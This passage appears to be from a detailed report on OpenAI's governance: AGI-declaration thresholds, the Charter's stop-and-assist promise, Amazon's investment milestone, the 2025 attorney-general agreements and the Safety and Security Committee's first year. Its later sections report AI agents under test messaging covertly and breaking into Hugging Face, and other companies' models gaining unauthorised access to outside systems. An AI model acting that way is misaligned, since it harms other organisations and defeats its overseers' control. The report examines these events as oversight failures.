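Now suppose all five judges rely on the same test results from the company. The results have an 80% chance of being sound, in which case each judge is right 80% of the time, and a 20% chance of being misleading, in which case each judge is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

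However, the panel does worse than before. The majority is right about 94% of the time with sound evidence but only about 16% of the time with misleading evidence, because most of the judges make the same mistake. Overall, it is right about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.16), so its gain over a single judge shrinks from 14 points to 9. More judges would barely help, since even an enormous panel would be right only when the evidence was sound, which is 80% of the time. If the judges simply accepted the company's conclusion, five would be no better than one.

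Better evidence helps much more. If independent testing cut the chance of misleading results from 20% to 5%, the same five judges would be right about 90% of the time. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a panel with a limited budget should spend it on its own tests before appointing more members. The calculation also assumes there is a right answer. If two judges think "most work" includes plumbing and three do not, their vote mainly settles what the contract means.

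### Declaring too early or too late

Under the October 2025 terms, a panel could have ended payments to Microsoft of about $2 billion a quarter, based on the third quarter's revenue. Verifying AGI at the wrong time would cost Microsoft that sum for each quarter the panel was early, or OpenAI the same sum for each quarter it was late, and a refund could correct either error.

Under the 2019 terms, a wrong decision about AGI would have affected more than money. A false declaration would have stopped Microsoft from selling a very good product that was not AGI. If the board had declared too late, Microsoft could have been selling a real AGI under a commercial licence while the nonprofit was still deciding whether to withhold it.

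An early declaration does the public some harm, because unnecessary restrictions delay useful products and people may ignore the next warning. A late one may mean that safeguards arrive after the release, which is probably far worse if the system is dangerous.

How sure a panel should be before declaring AGI depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that a model is AGI, *E* the harm from declaring wrongly and *L* the harm from missing it. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*E* from declaring and *pL* from waiting, so declaring is better when *p* is greater than *E*/(*E* + *L*). If the two errors are equally harmful, as with the revenue share, the panel should declare only when AGI is more likely than not. If missing AGI is nine times as harmful, as it might be for safeguards, the panel should declare when the probability is above 10%.

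A panel that put Astra's chance of qualifying at 20% should therefore refuse to end the payments but support extra safeguards. The two decisions need different thresholds even when based on the same evidence, so it was a mistake to attach so many consequences to the single word "AGI".

### What a decidable trigger would specify

OpenAI has since proposed something easier to measure, though for setting safety limits, not for testing whether a model is AGI. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) summarises the proposal, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, in an essay credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower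 numbers meaning better prediction.

Anyone with the model and the text can calculate perplexity, so it is much easier to apply than the Charter's definition. But the number depends on which text the evaluators choose, and a model that has trained on that text will look better than it is, so a trigger that used perplexity would have to specify the text and keep it secret. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can do a particular job.

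For a trigger about work, the test could be a set of paid projects from occupations that together account for more than half of all wages. To limit contamination, an evaluator would collect new projects after the developer had fixed the model version. The contract would name the harness, the effort setting and the maximum cost per project. It would also need a procedure for removing flawed projects before anyone saw the scores.

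A 50% threshold is too imprecise unless it allows for chance. On 240 projects, the size of the Remote Labor Index, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a model that scored 53% might have a true success rate of 50% or lower. With 1,000 projects, the margin falls to about three points. The contract could require the whole margin to lie above 50%, or require the model to pass again on new projects.

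The two companies could choose the evaluator together and split its fee equally, and a neutral body could appoint one if they did not agree. Human experts would grade the work without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. The evaluator would need access to the system customers use, the developer's internal version, and full records of the model's actions, so that it could look for cheating. It would also need the right to run tests the developer had not seen.

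The contract should also set deadlines. Either company, not only OpenAI, could request a determination, and the evaluator might have 90 days to give one. OpenAI replaced Astra in 75 days, so a model could be replaced before its ruling. The ruling should therefore also cover later versions unless the developer shows that they are less capable. The contract would state whether AGI is dated from the request, the test or the ruling, because billions of dollars could depend on the date.

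Either side could appeal once, within perhaps 30 days, to reviewers who had not taken part. The reviewers could correct a grading error or order a new test, but they could not rewrite the definition. During the appeal, a neutral account could hold the disputed payments. Any extra safeguards would stay in force, because a company cannot undo the release of a dangerous model the way it can repay money with interest.

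## Two other AGI triggers: OpenAI's promise to stop competing and Amazon's investment

AGI could also trigger commitments outside OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Since 2018, OpenAI has promised to stop competing if a suitable rival comes close to AGI first. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest another $35 billion in OpenAI, on conditions that reportedly included AGI. Unlike Amazon's condition, which would have brought in money if met, the promise would require OpenAI to give up its lead.

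### The stop-and-assist promise

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI says it made this promise because it worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical condition.

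In OpenAI's Charter, "stop competing" could mean that OpenAI stops training new models, or that it also withdraws ChatGPT from sale. "Assisting" could mean lending researchers and computing power, or handing over OpenAI's best models. The Charter also has no rule for what happens if the rival then fails or turns out to be less careful than it seemed.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles that does not mention stepping aside for another project, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. Euronews also quoted Altman as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the solution is to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring". That is hard to reconcile with a promise to help one project build AGI first.

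But OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Charter on OpenAI's website still included the commitment in September 2026. The restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it carries out its mission. This makes the promise more secure than it was in 2018, though perhaps not permanent. The campaigners list six actions for which the Group needs the Foundation's written approval, which include changing the mission but not amending the Charter. They found that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it now regards the commitment, and asked it to confirm in its first annual report that the commitment still holds and to describe any preparations.

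### Who would decide

The Charter does not name a decision-maker. OpenAI Group's board is the obvious one, since it directs the company that would have to stop. Its directors normally balance profit against the mission, but the restructuring agreements require them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. There is a good argument that the promise counts as one, because the Charter puts it under the heading "Long-term safety". However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. If the directors treated the question as a commercial one, they could weigh the stockholders' losses and might lawfully decide to keep competing.

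The Foundation could intervene by replacing directors who refused to act. It might also have to consent to the assistance. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Group needs the Foundation's written approval before selling material assets. This requirement might cover a transfer of the Group's best models to a rival. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its known powers do not include ordering OpenAI to help another company.

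### Applying the two-year condition

"A better-than-even chance within two years" means a median arrival date less than two years away. For an assessment made on December 1, 2026, the median would have to fall before December 1, 2028.

OpenAI's leaders have given dates well inside that window. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI also has a target, though not a forecast, of building an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. A rival with even odds of keeping to the same schedule would meet the condition if automated research counted as AGI, but might be far from meeting it if the definition included physical work.

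Opinions about a rival's existing models differ in the same way. A board that shared Ethan Mollick's view of Claude Fable 5.2 and didn't count physical work could conclude that Anthropic was already close to AGI, while a board that relied on Epoch AI's workplace tests could reasonably wait.

Even with an agreed definition, the directors would have to choose between forecasters. Suppose three forecasters each think the monthly chance of AGI arriving stays constant until someone builds it, but they put the median date one, four and ten years away. If the median is *m* years away, the chance of AGI within two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/*m*). The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI and two rivals are equally likely to be first.

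| Median date for AGI | Chance that someone builds it within two years | Chance that a particular rival builds it first within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 75% | 25% |
| 4 years away | 29% | 10% |
| 10 years away | 13% | 4% |

Only the first forecaster gives a better than 50% chance that anyone will build AGI in time. If the board consulted a fourth forecaster who agreed with the first, the four forecasts would have an average of 48% and a median of 52%, so the result would depend on how the directors combined them.

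The last column shows a bigger problem, which is that the Charter's condition concerns one project, not the whole industry. If "success" means building AGI first, no rival in an even three-way race can pass 50%, even if AGI is certain to arrive within two years. The promise would then apply when one rival was far ahead but not in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about. If "success" only means building AGI at all, several rivals could pass 50% at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to assist.

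OpenAI's forecast for itself also matters, because the promise covers only a project that comes close to building AGI "before we do". If Altman is right about OpenAI's internal system, no rival can come close first, and the promise does not apply. Directors who accept their chief executive's optimistic forecast can therefore excuse OpenAI from the promise without assessing its rivals.

### What the board would need to know about a rival

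The directors would need to see how the rival's internal models perform when run on the same tests and with the same surrounding software as OpenAI's own. Public benchmarks would not be enough, since a company's best model may be one it has not released. The directors would also need to know how much of the rival's research its internal models already do and how much computing power the rival has for its next training run.

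The rival would have reasons to keep most of this secret, and possibly to exaggerate it if it wanted OpenAI to stop competing. An outside evaluator could test both companies' models in confidence and tell each board only whether the other company had passed an agreed threshold. Without such testing, OpenAI's directors would depend on what their managers had gathered or guessed, and those managers would be judging whether their own company should stop. The campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so it may have nobody to check the managers' assessment.

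The directors would also have to decide whether the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". This condition may offer the easiest way to avoid keeping the promise. During 2026, models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and a board that wanted to keep competing could cite those incidents. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, because the campaigners consider its own models' attack on Hugging Face arguably the most serious incident of this kind.

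### The competition-law objection

OpenAI could lawfully stop developing AI on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to stop is much riskier legally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plain agreement between competitors not to compete is the standard example. Good motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

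The Charter's "case-by-case agreements" are therefore the part most exposed to legal challenge. A merger would be a more familiar legal route, and OpenAI's directors discussed one with Anthropic in November 2023, but competition authorities could review it and try to block it. OpenAI could reduce the risk by asking the authorities for guidance in advance, or by stopping first and negotiating the assistance separately. Both would take time, and the Charter's example allows only two years.

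### Amazon's $35 billion

On February 25, 2026, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a share listing. The terms were still being negotiated, according to The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

The signed version is less specific. In Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a securities filing dated February 27, the company agreed to buy the remaining shares upon a US listing of OpenAI's shares or "OpenAI meeting specified milestones", whichever came first. The filing does not mention AGI. The agreement itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the public copy omits the definition.

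Altman told CNBC that day, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a signal that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But his remark is compatible with The Information's report, because a payment triggered by AGI would not end the deal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also described the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone. However, Amazon announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months", which would have been an ambitious schedule for reaching AGI. The milestone was probably technical and may have been AGI by some definition, but this can't be confirmed from the published text.

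The agreement required OpenAI Group to notify Amazon within two business days of the milestone, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer also had to sign a certificate, but it covered the company's representations and contractual duties, not the milestone. The visible terms provide for no outside expert and give the Foundation no role, though the missing definition might. If Amazon had disputed a notice, a Delaware judge would have heard the case without a jury, and only the companies could enforce the agreement.

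Under the Microsoft contract then in force, an expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI. If Amazon's milestone was also AGI, OpenAI could have told Amazon that it had reached AGI and collected $35 billion while the panel was still considering the same claim, or after the panel had rejected it.

### Amazon paid without a declared milestone

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter, repeated the two conditions unchanged. By July 31, Amazon had paid the full $35 billion, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain the payments.

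Two news sites, Taiwan's UDN (*亞馬遜500億美元投資OpenAI全數到位 取得約5%持股*) and Greece's LiFO (*Amazon*), relayed a Financial Times report that the conditions had not been met. UDN added that Amazon agreed to pay in full after the April amendment to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Amazon paid in two instalments, which supports this account. The agreement let Amazon buy "all or any portion" of the shares at any time, but a milestone would have obliged it to buy all of them, so the instalments look like voluntary purchases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the public copy omits some words from the milestone clause and the agreement allowed partial purchases if the law prevented a full one. Amazon also had little to gain by waiting. Its commitment would have ended if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI ended, but the April amendment removed Microsoft's objection to that collaboration. UDN also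 reports that OpenAI expected to list in 2027, which would have forced Amazon to pay anyway.

Full payment ended the commitment, so the milestone, whatever it was, no longer has any effect. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever claimed to have reached it.

### How the two triggers affect directors' judgement

Amazon received shares for its $35 billion, so the money was not a prize for reaching AGI. It had agreed to buy 50.9 million shares at about $688 each. If OpenAI's shares had later been worth $1,000, Amazon would have saved about $15.9 billion by buying at the agreed price and would have had reason to buy without a milestone. If they had been worth only $500, Amazon would have overpaid by about $9.6 billion and presumably would have bought only if forced.

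The milestone therefore mattered most when Amazon did not want the shares. Real AGI would probably have made them more valuable, so a forced sale was most likely when OpenAI needed cash and its technology did not impress investors. The directors would then have had the strongest reason to find that OpenAI had reached the milestone, even though outside support for that finding would have been at its weakest.

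The stop-and-assist promise has the opposite effect, because finding that a rival is close to AGI could destroy much of OpenAI's commercial value. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. If stopping halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose about $100 billion that it could have spent on charity. Its directors could still approve stopping, since their duty is to the mission, but they would have to persuade employees who own shares and who forced an earlier board to reverse its decision in 2023.

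The two triggers concern different companies' systems, but both depend on where the directors set the threshold for AGI. If Amazon's milestone was AGI, a low threshold would have let OpenAI claim Amazon's money, and once OpenAI had AGI itself, no rival could have reached it first. With a high threshold, OpenAI would have had to wait for the money, but it could have said that no rival was close and carried on competing. The promise would require OpenAI to stop competing only if a rival was near the threshold and OpenAI was not, and the directors could change the threshold to avoid that.

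A board could limit this freedom by adopting one written definition before any money or promise depended on it, and by asking people with no stake in OpenAI to apply it to every company's models. OpenAI has announced neither step. Amazon's payment removed one reason to declare AGI early, but OpenAI's investors and staff still have a financial reason to hope that its directors never decide a rival is close enough to AGI to assist.

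## What OpenAI promised two attorneys general in 2025

The OpenAI Foundation's power over OpenAI now depends heavily on promises the company made to California and Delaware. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025). The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with nearly the same commitments. In return, neither state opposed the creation of OpenAI Group.

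### Why the attorneys general had a say

State attorneys general can't usually review how a private company divides its shares, but they could review OpenAI's plan because a charity controlled the company, and that control was a valuable charitable asset. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity law also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. If OpenAI's nonprofit had given up control for less than it was worth, investors would have gained at the public's expense.

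In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) interprets this as leaving the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers. The attorneys general would also have lost influence, because their special authority over charities would no longer have covered the business. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan emerged, and she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine it. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise".

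The nonprofit's board already had a Safety and Security Committee. When the board created it in May 2024, Altman was a member, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own staff's safety work. That September, the board made it an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a 2025 interview with Tyler Whitmer. (Whitmer is a lawyer who also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's assessments, so the two are not independent sources.)

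The states number the commitments differently, as a comparison by Not For Private Gain shows:

| Commitment | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the Group's directors through Class N shares | 2 | 1 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | 8 | 6 |
| Committee oversees safety and has an approval right | 9 | 7 |
| Committee's chair observes the Group's board | 10 | 8 |
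| Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | 11 | 9 |
| Group supplies staff and resources | 13 | 11 |
| Second Foundation-only director within a year | 14 | 12 |
| Annual public report | 17 | 15 |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | 18 | 16 |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |

### Class N shares

The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N. Under paragraph 2 of the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint the Group's directors while the Foundation holds these shares. The board can also remove directors, and it may decide to give up the shares. Under paragraph 19, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a charter change that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change,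 but the memorandum doesn't give him a veto.

Other stockholders can also remove directors, but they cannot choose the replacements. According to Not For Private Gain, a removal takes a two-thirds vote, and stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the stock at the time of the restructuring, so if it had opposed a removal, the owners of about 90% of the other shares (66.7% out of 74%) would have had to vote in favour. Microsoft, with 27%, could then have blocked the removal. Later share sales have probably diluted the Foundation's stake and made a removal somewhat easier.

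### Considering only the mission

Paragraph 8 requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with "safety and security issues". The rule is in an article of the Group's certificate of incorporation that the Group can't amend without the Foundation's written approval.

Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first year but might help criminals attack hospitals, and six more months of work would reduce that risk. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could consider the revenue when deciding whether to delay, but the Group's directors could not. They could still argue that a delay would harm the mission, because a less careful rival might release a similar model first or because the income would pay for safety research. OpenAI already makes a mission-based case for wide release. Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that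 "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who cared only about revenue could use the same arguments, so a breach of the rule would be hard to prove without minutes or emails that showed the director's motive.

The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a plain reading the committee can't count a rise in the value of the Foundation's stake as a reason to approve a release, even though the Foundation would spend the money on charity. Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation's right to extra shares if the price rises steeply could bias the committee towards speed.

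Another objection is that neither body's mission explicitly mentions safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that, as a result, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it." The short version of the mission does omit safety, but the nonprofit's 2020 certificate, quoted by 80,000 Hours, adds that the nonprofit may support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology. Paragraph 3 keeps the mission as the certificate defined it when OpenAI signed. The word "may" makes safety work optional, though it is hard to see how a dangerous AGI could benefit all of humanity.

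### From an internal test to a halted release

Paragraph 9 gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", and an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. Paragraph 11 adds the power to require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model in March and wants to release it in June. On paper, the process would go roughly as follows:

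1. OpenAI's staff test the model. They choose the tests and decide how hard to push for dangerous behaviour, so the committee depends on them both for the results and for knowing what they left untested.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The committee depends on this group to pass on any doubts or dissent.
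3. Managers decide whether the release needs the committee's approval. They would presumably ask about a major new model, but they might treat a small update or a new tool for an existing model as routine. The committee might then hear of it only after the release.
4. Managers send the committee their evidence. Under paragraph 10, Kolter can attend the Group's board and committee meetings, and he receives everything managers regularly send that board, plus any other safety information they give it. Managers therefore can't tell the Group's board more about safety than they tell him, but they could leave both uninformed.
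5. The committee approves the release, asks for more data, requires safeguards or halts the release. Its decision can only be as good as the evidence from the earlier steps.
6. If the committee requires a safeguard, staff build it and test the model again. The committee depends on them once more to learn whether it works.

Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested two delays, so it has made some use of these powers. But managers can't report problems they have missed. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages, but the team didn't understand the significance. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

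The Hugging Face attack also exposes a possible gap in paragraph 11, which mentions halting a release. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so a veto over releases would have come too late. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", which could reasonably include stopping a test or a training run, especially since the committee oversees development as well, but the memorandum doesn't say so explicitly.

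Paragraph 13 partly solves the information problem. The Group must give the Foundation free access to the employees, research and AI models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for engineers and enough computing power to repeat the most important tests. The engineers would still have careers at the company they were checking, and perhaps shares in it, so the Foundation would also need some staff of its own.

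Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the Group must provide what the Foundation reasonably requires, but the Foundation doesn't have to ask for anything. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website's review of the first year, overstates this provision by claiming that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Inside Philanthropy reported that by mid-2026 the Foundation had hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations but still had no executive director.

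OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These outside assessors could also give the committee evidence that managers had not prepared, provided that their findings reached it without managers editing them first.

### What the attorneys general see

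The attorneys general depend on OpenAI for information too. Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to make the Group's senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. It doesn't require meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, the obvious body to ask about a disputed release. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. Because these meetings are private, outsiders can't tell how much information it has provided.

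Paragraph 28 records that Bonta relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's information and statements when he agreed not to object. He can reconsider if OpenAI left out material facts, but he first has to discover the omission. California sued OpenAI and the Foundation in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI had answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

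Under paragraph 17, the Group must publish a progress report at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026, but none seems to have appeared since.

### What remains unpublished

The committee's exact powers depend on three things that OpenAI has not published. The most basic is what "safety and security" means. The phrase clearly covers releasing a model that can write malicious software. It is less clear whether it covers a Pentagon contract, lobbying against an AI law, or doubling the computing power for a training run. If these are ordinary business matters, the Group's directors may weigh profit and don't need the committee's approval.

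Paragraph 8 supports a broad interpretation because it applies the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. The committee could therefore bring a doubtful matter under the rule by acting on it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, suggested that if the members could define safety and security themselves, they could put almost any condition on releases. But the memorandum doesn't specify who settles disagreements about the definition.

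A contract between the Foundation and the Group creates the approval right and might answer that question. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general, but the public hasn't seen it. Paragraph 9 adds only that the right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI has not described that practice in detail. If managers used to consult the committee only on major releases, they could argue that it has no right to approve anything else.

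The third document is a September 15, 2024 written consent of the nonprofit's board that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum quotes only one clause of it. The rest might show whether the committee can hire advisers, demand documents or stop internal tests. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, so the state could notice if the Foundation weakened it. Members of the public couldn't notice such a change because they don't know what the committee's original powers were.

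### Two boards with nearly the same members

By September 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all except Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sat on the Group's board. When the Foundation votes on whether to dismiss a Group director, those nine are judging themselves or fellow members of the Group's board. Not For Private Gain argues that even a conscientious director would struggle to keep the two roles separate. It adds that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

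OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. One practical benefit is that nine Foundation directors take part in the Group's decisions and see its board papers, so they know far more about the company than outsiders who only received a summary would. The annual training in paragraph 21 is meant to address the conflict between their two sets of duties, but one of the trainers is the Group's own chief compliance officer.

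Christiano joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee and is a nonvoting observer on the Group's board. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal appears to apply only to his government job, so he can presumably still vote on OpenAI's releases.

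Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director, and the *Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement. But the memorandum's wording leaves some doubt. Paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the Group's board. OpenAI's own description of its structure also said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's summary, which requires only that two directors not serve on the Group's board. However, he was new to the Foundation's board, so everyone who already served on both boards continued to do so.

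The committee has the same problem on a smaller scale. If nobody has left since November 2025, it has five members, and three of them (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the Group's board and could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano. The agreements bar only the chair from sitting on the Group's board.

Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. According to the *Report Card*, evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. The *Report Card* also reports that Altman owns about $1.7 billion of Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI start-up that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez leads Nubank and Robin Vince leads BNY, both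 significant OpenAI customers according to Not For Private Gain.

None of this shows that a director voted improperly, and some ties are more serious than others. A bank that buys ChatGPT subscriptions could probably switch to another supplier, but a chip maker with a $20 billion contract depends on OpenAI's continued growth. D'Angelo's reported stake matters most for safety because he sits on the committee that can slow that growth. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's board decides who counts as independent and hasn't explained its reasoning. Altman is the only director who fails the narrowest test of independence, because he is the only one who works for OpenAI.

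### Whether it was a good settlement

The attorneys general have a good case for their agreement with OpenAI if the alternative was the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had no committee with power over the business, and its stake would reportedly have been worth about $30 billion instead of $130 billion. Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI prioritises safety. OpenAI claimed in *Built to benefit everyone* to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It does give a charity more formal power than Google DeepMind does, since Google's own managers approve DeepMind's releases.

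The settlement looks worse beside the structure it replaced. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and could put the mission first in every decision, including those about lobbying or sales. Its new stake is probably worth more than its old right to profits above the investors' caps if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the old right could have been worth far more if OpenAI had built AGI and earned enormous profits. Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

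The *Report Card* is harsher, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It cites the closure of four safety teams over roughly two years. Closing a team doesn't prove that its work stopped, since the staff may have moved elsewhere in the company. Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is stronger evidence about how OpenAI sees the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and the Group the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was explaining why the Foundation has no safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe all its duties. But the agreements give the Foundation the final decision on releases, and one might have expected Taylor, as its chair, to mention that.

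In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain warned that they could protect the mission only to the extent that the nonprofit board could. The final agreements reduce that risk by letting the states enforce specific promises, such as the annual report and the committee's right to halt a release. The states would still struggle to show that the committee had failed to act if the matter fell outside its secret remit. OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the 2024 consent and the approval contract, with sensitive security details redacted.

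## The Safety and Security Committee's first year

The October 2025 agreements let the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) halt a release but didn't require it to publish its decisions. Most of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from a few sentences of testimony that its chair, Zico Kolter, gave on May 12, 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Kolter's testimony

Not For Private Gain quotes a transcript in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

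This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. Not For Private Gain relies on it to rate OpenAI as compliant with the promise that the SSC can require safeguards or halt a release. But the quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the risks that worried the committee. The SSC has been independent since September 2024, so one or both of the formal requests may predate the agreements. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed anything during the delays, which could have been two months to rebuild a safeguard or only two days to finish a test report.

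The informal delays are harder to interpret. They suggest that the members read the evidence and noticed gaps, but also that managers repeatedly sent them incomplete evidence. Managers may not have pushed back because they respected the committee, or because the delays did too little harm to argue about. A request to delay a model while a rival was about to launch a better one would have been a harder test, but nobody has said whether the committee made one.

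Kolter was talking about delays to models before their final review. The committee also oversees model development, where OpenAI's most serious known safety failure began.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers later revealed that agents had been communicating on an internal message board since May 12, the day Kolter testified.

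OpenAI conceded in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Sabin (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their own review on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the reviewers had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The review was mainly about what OpenAI's models had done and why, so it is better evidence about the models than about the managers. OpenAI's report doesn't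 fill that gap because, as Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), it doesn't explain employees' reasoning.

The table also includes OpenAI's later framework for disclosing incidents, which Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes.

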